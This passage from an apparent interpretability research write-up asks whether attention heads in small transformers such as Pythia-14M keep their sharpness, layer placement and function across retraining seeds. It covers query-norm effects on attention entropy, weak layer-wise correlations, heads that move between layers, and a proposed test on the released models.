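Doubling a query doubles all the scores it produces, so the largest attention weight after the softmax grows. *Norm×Direction* (2025) proves more generally that a longer query vector lowers the entropy of softmax attention, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. Entropy near zero means that a few weights dominate, as *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) notes. If layers with large query weights have sharper attention, the correlation suggests that sharp attention is less likely to survive retraining, contrary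 to the hypothesis.

This is still only a lead. The norm of the query weights does not determine how sharp the attention is, because doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every score unchanged. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) proves a lower bound on attention entropy that depends on the product of the query and key weights. Very sharp attention therefore requires a large product, though a large product does not guarantee it.

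The correlations are also less reliable than they look. Each is computed across the layers of one configuration, so in the eight two-layer configurations it can only be 1 or −1. The other 18 correlations are all negative, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96, but each is computed from only 4, 8 or 12 layers, and only four would be individually significant at the 5% level. The configurations also share a dip in stability in the middle layers, so anything that tends to be larger there would correlate with low stability in most of them.

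Finally, sharper attention can lower the cosine even if the top token changes no more often. In the table above, a changed top token lowers it by 0.03 when the weights are nearly even and by 0.74 when the largest weight is 0.8. AdamW may likewise have raised the scores by making attention flatter. Bali and colleagues confirmed that AdamW reduced the size of the heads' outputs, but they did not report whether it lowered the maximum attention weights.

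### The same job in a different layer

Same-layer matching can miss a head's counterpart. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models resolve ambiguous words. In "She liked the marinated lamb", "marinated" shows that "lamb" means food, while in "She liked the friendly lamb", "friendly" shows that it means an animal. They measured how much weight each head gives the disambiguating word when it processes "lamb", and how well the model's representations of ambiguous words predict people's judgments of whether two uses have related meanings.

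They repeated these measurements on nine instances of Pythia-14M, trained on the same data with different seeds. In every instance, attention to the disambiguating word changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, and performance improved sharply at similar points. But the head with the most attention to that word was in layer 3 in about half of the instances and in layer 4 in the others.

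If five instances have a given head in layer 3 and four have it in layer 4, the head is in different layers in 20 of the 36 possible pairs (56%), and same-layer matching would compare it with the wrong candidates in those pairs. The cross-layer test by Bali and colleagues is consistent with this, since the best match for a head in the middle layers was often in a neighbouring layer. But the average score rose only slightly, so moves between layers probably explain only a small part of the dip.

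Previous-token heads in Pythia-14M also formed in either layer 3 or layer 4, according to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, which covers nine seeds in each of four model sizes. The rise of previous-token attention during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size, but the correlation still reached 0.95 between models of different sizes. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate strongly.

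In some much smaller models, the location of specialized attention also varies between training runs. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports one seed in which the first layer's attention specialized instead of the second's, with comparable accuracy. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained several thousand instances of a three-layer transformer in which three different circuits could solve the task, and studied how the initial parameters affect which one the model learns. That model has one head per layer, so differences between its instances can't be due to the order of heads within a layer.

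### A large weight on "marinated"

In the main release of Pythia-14M, one head in layer 3 gives the disambiguating word an average weight of 0.76. Much of that weight depended on the word's position rather than its bearing on the noun's meaning. The original sentences always placed the disambiguating word directly before the noun. When Rivière and Trott inserted a neutral phrase between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the head's attention moved mostly to "of". Still, in the original sentences the head gave disambiguating words somewhat more weight than it gave previous words in general. Another head in the same layer kept attending to "friendly" after the change.

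Both heads still affected the model's score on ambiguous words. Rivière and Trott set the heads' query and key parameters to zero, which removes most of what makes a head attend to one token over another. As a percentage of its original value, the score fell about 21 points more than when they did the same to two other heads in the layer. In Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads instead of 24, disabling the corresponding heads had a very small effect, perhaps because other heads do similar work.

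The tests with inserted phrases and disabling covered only the main releases, not the nine retrained instances. A large weight on the word before the noun recurs across seeds, in one layer or another, but it could come from a head that tracks meaning in one instance and a head that tracks position in the next. Both heads would produce nearly the same heatmap on the original sentences.

### Sorting the released models by largest weight

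Bali and colleagues published their code and the parameters of all their models, so a direct test of large weights would need no further training. The test could use half of the prompts to match each head in the base model with one head anywhere in a retrained instance. On the other half, it could take the largest weight in each row of the base model, leave out rows where that weight is on a sink, and sort the remaining rows into bins by its size. It could then compute the top-token agreement between matched heads in each bin. Using separate prompts for matching and testing prevents the matching from inflating the agreement.

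Repeating the calculation with a fixed rule, such as "always the previous token", would show how much agreement comes from position alone. Each of the 24 smaller configurations has 50 instances, which make 1,225 pairs, so every instance can be used as the base model in turn.
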